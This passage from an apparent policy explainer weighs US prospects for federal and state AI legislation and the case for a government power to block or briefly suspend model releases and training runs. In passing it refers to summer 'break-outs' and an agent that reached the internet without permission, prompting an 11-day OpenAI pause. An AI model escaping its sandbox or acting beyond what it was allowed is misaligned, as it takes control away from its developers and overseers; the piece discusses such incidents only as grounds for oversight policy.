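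Even so, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. A law he dislikes is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless the politics change sharply, perhaps after another serious incident.

States face fewer obstacles. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Any new requirements in 2027 are therefore most likely to come from state laws, perhaps with audits modelled on Illinois's.

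### The power to block

Amodei's June proposal, modelled on aircraft certification, would let the government block a model that failed its tests. In November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for a similar power, but only over models that pose a catastrophic risk.

The best argument for a power to stop a model is that disclosure comes too late and penalties are too small. SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk assessment on the day it releases a model, so nobody outside the company can object first. A company that expects to gain billions by releasing a leading model early could treat a $1 million penalty as a fee.

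A statute could also replace the administration's case-by-case restrictions, such as those on Fable and GPT-5.6, with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Even developers who dislike regulation might prefer that.

Opponents can point out that the tests are unreliable, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that blocked a model on such evidence might lose in court, and one that approved it might give the public false confidence. Officials also tend to be blamed far more often for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one, so they may refuse too often. And an administration could use the power against a company it disliked.

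A power to block only releases would not have stopped any of the summer's break-outs, and the company could still use a blocked model internally for research. But an official who can also halt a training run, as Amodei proposed in November, needs to know much more about the company's work than one who tests a finished product.

A narrower power might avoid several of these difficulties. An agency could order a developer to suspend a particular test, training run or release for a few weeks if it had specific evidence of danger, such as an agent that had reached the internet without permission. A court would have to approve any extension. The agency would not need to measure exactly how capable the model was, and a mistaken order would delay the developer by weeks rather than years. OpenAI's own pause after its September incident lasted 11 days, so a leading developer can evidently survive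 a short stop.

But the agency could issue such an order only if it learned of the escape, and a developer might not have to report it under the definitions California and New York now use.
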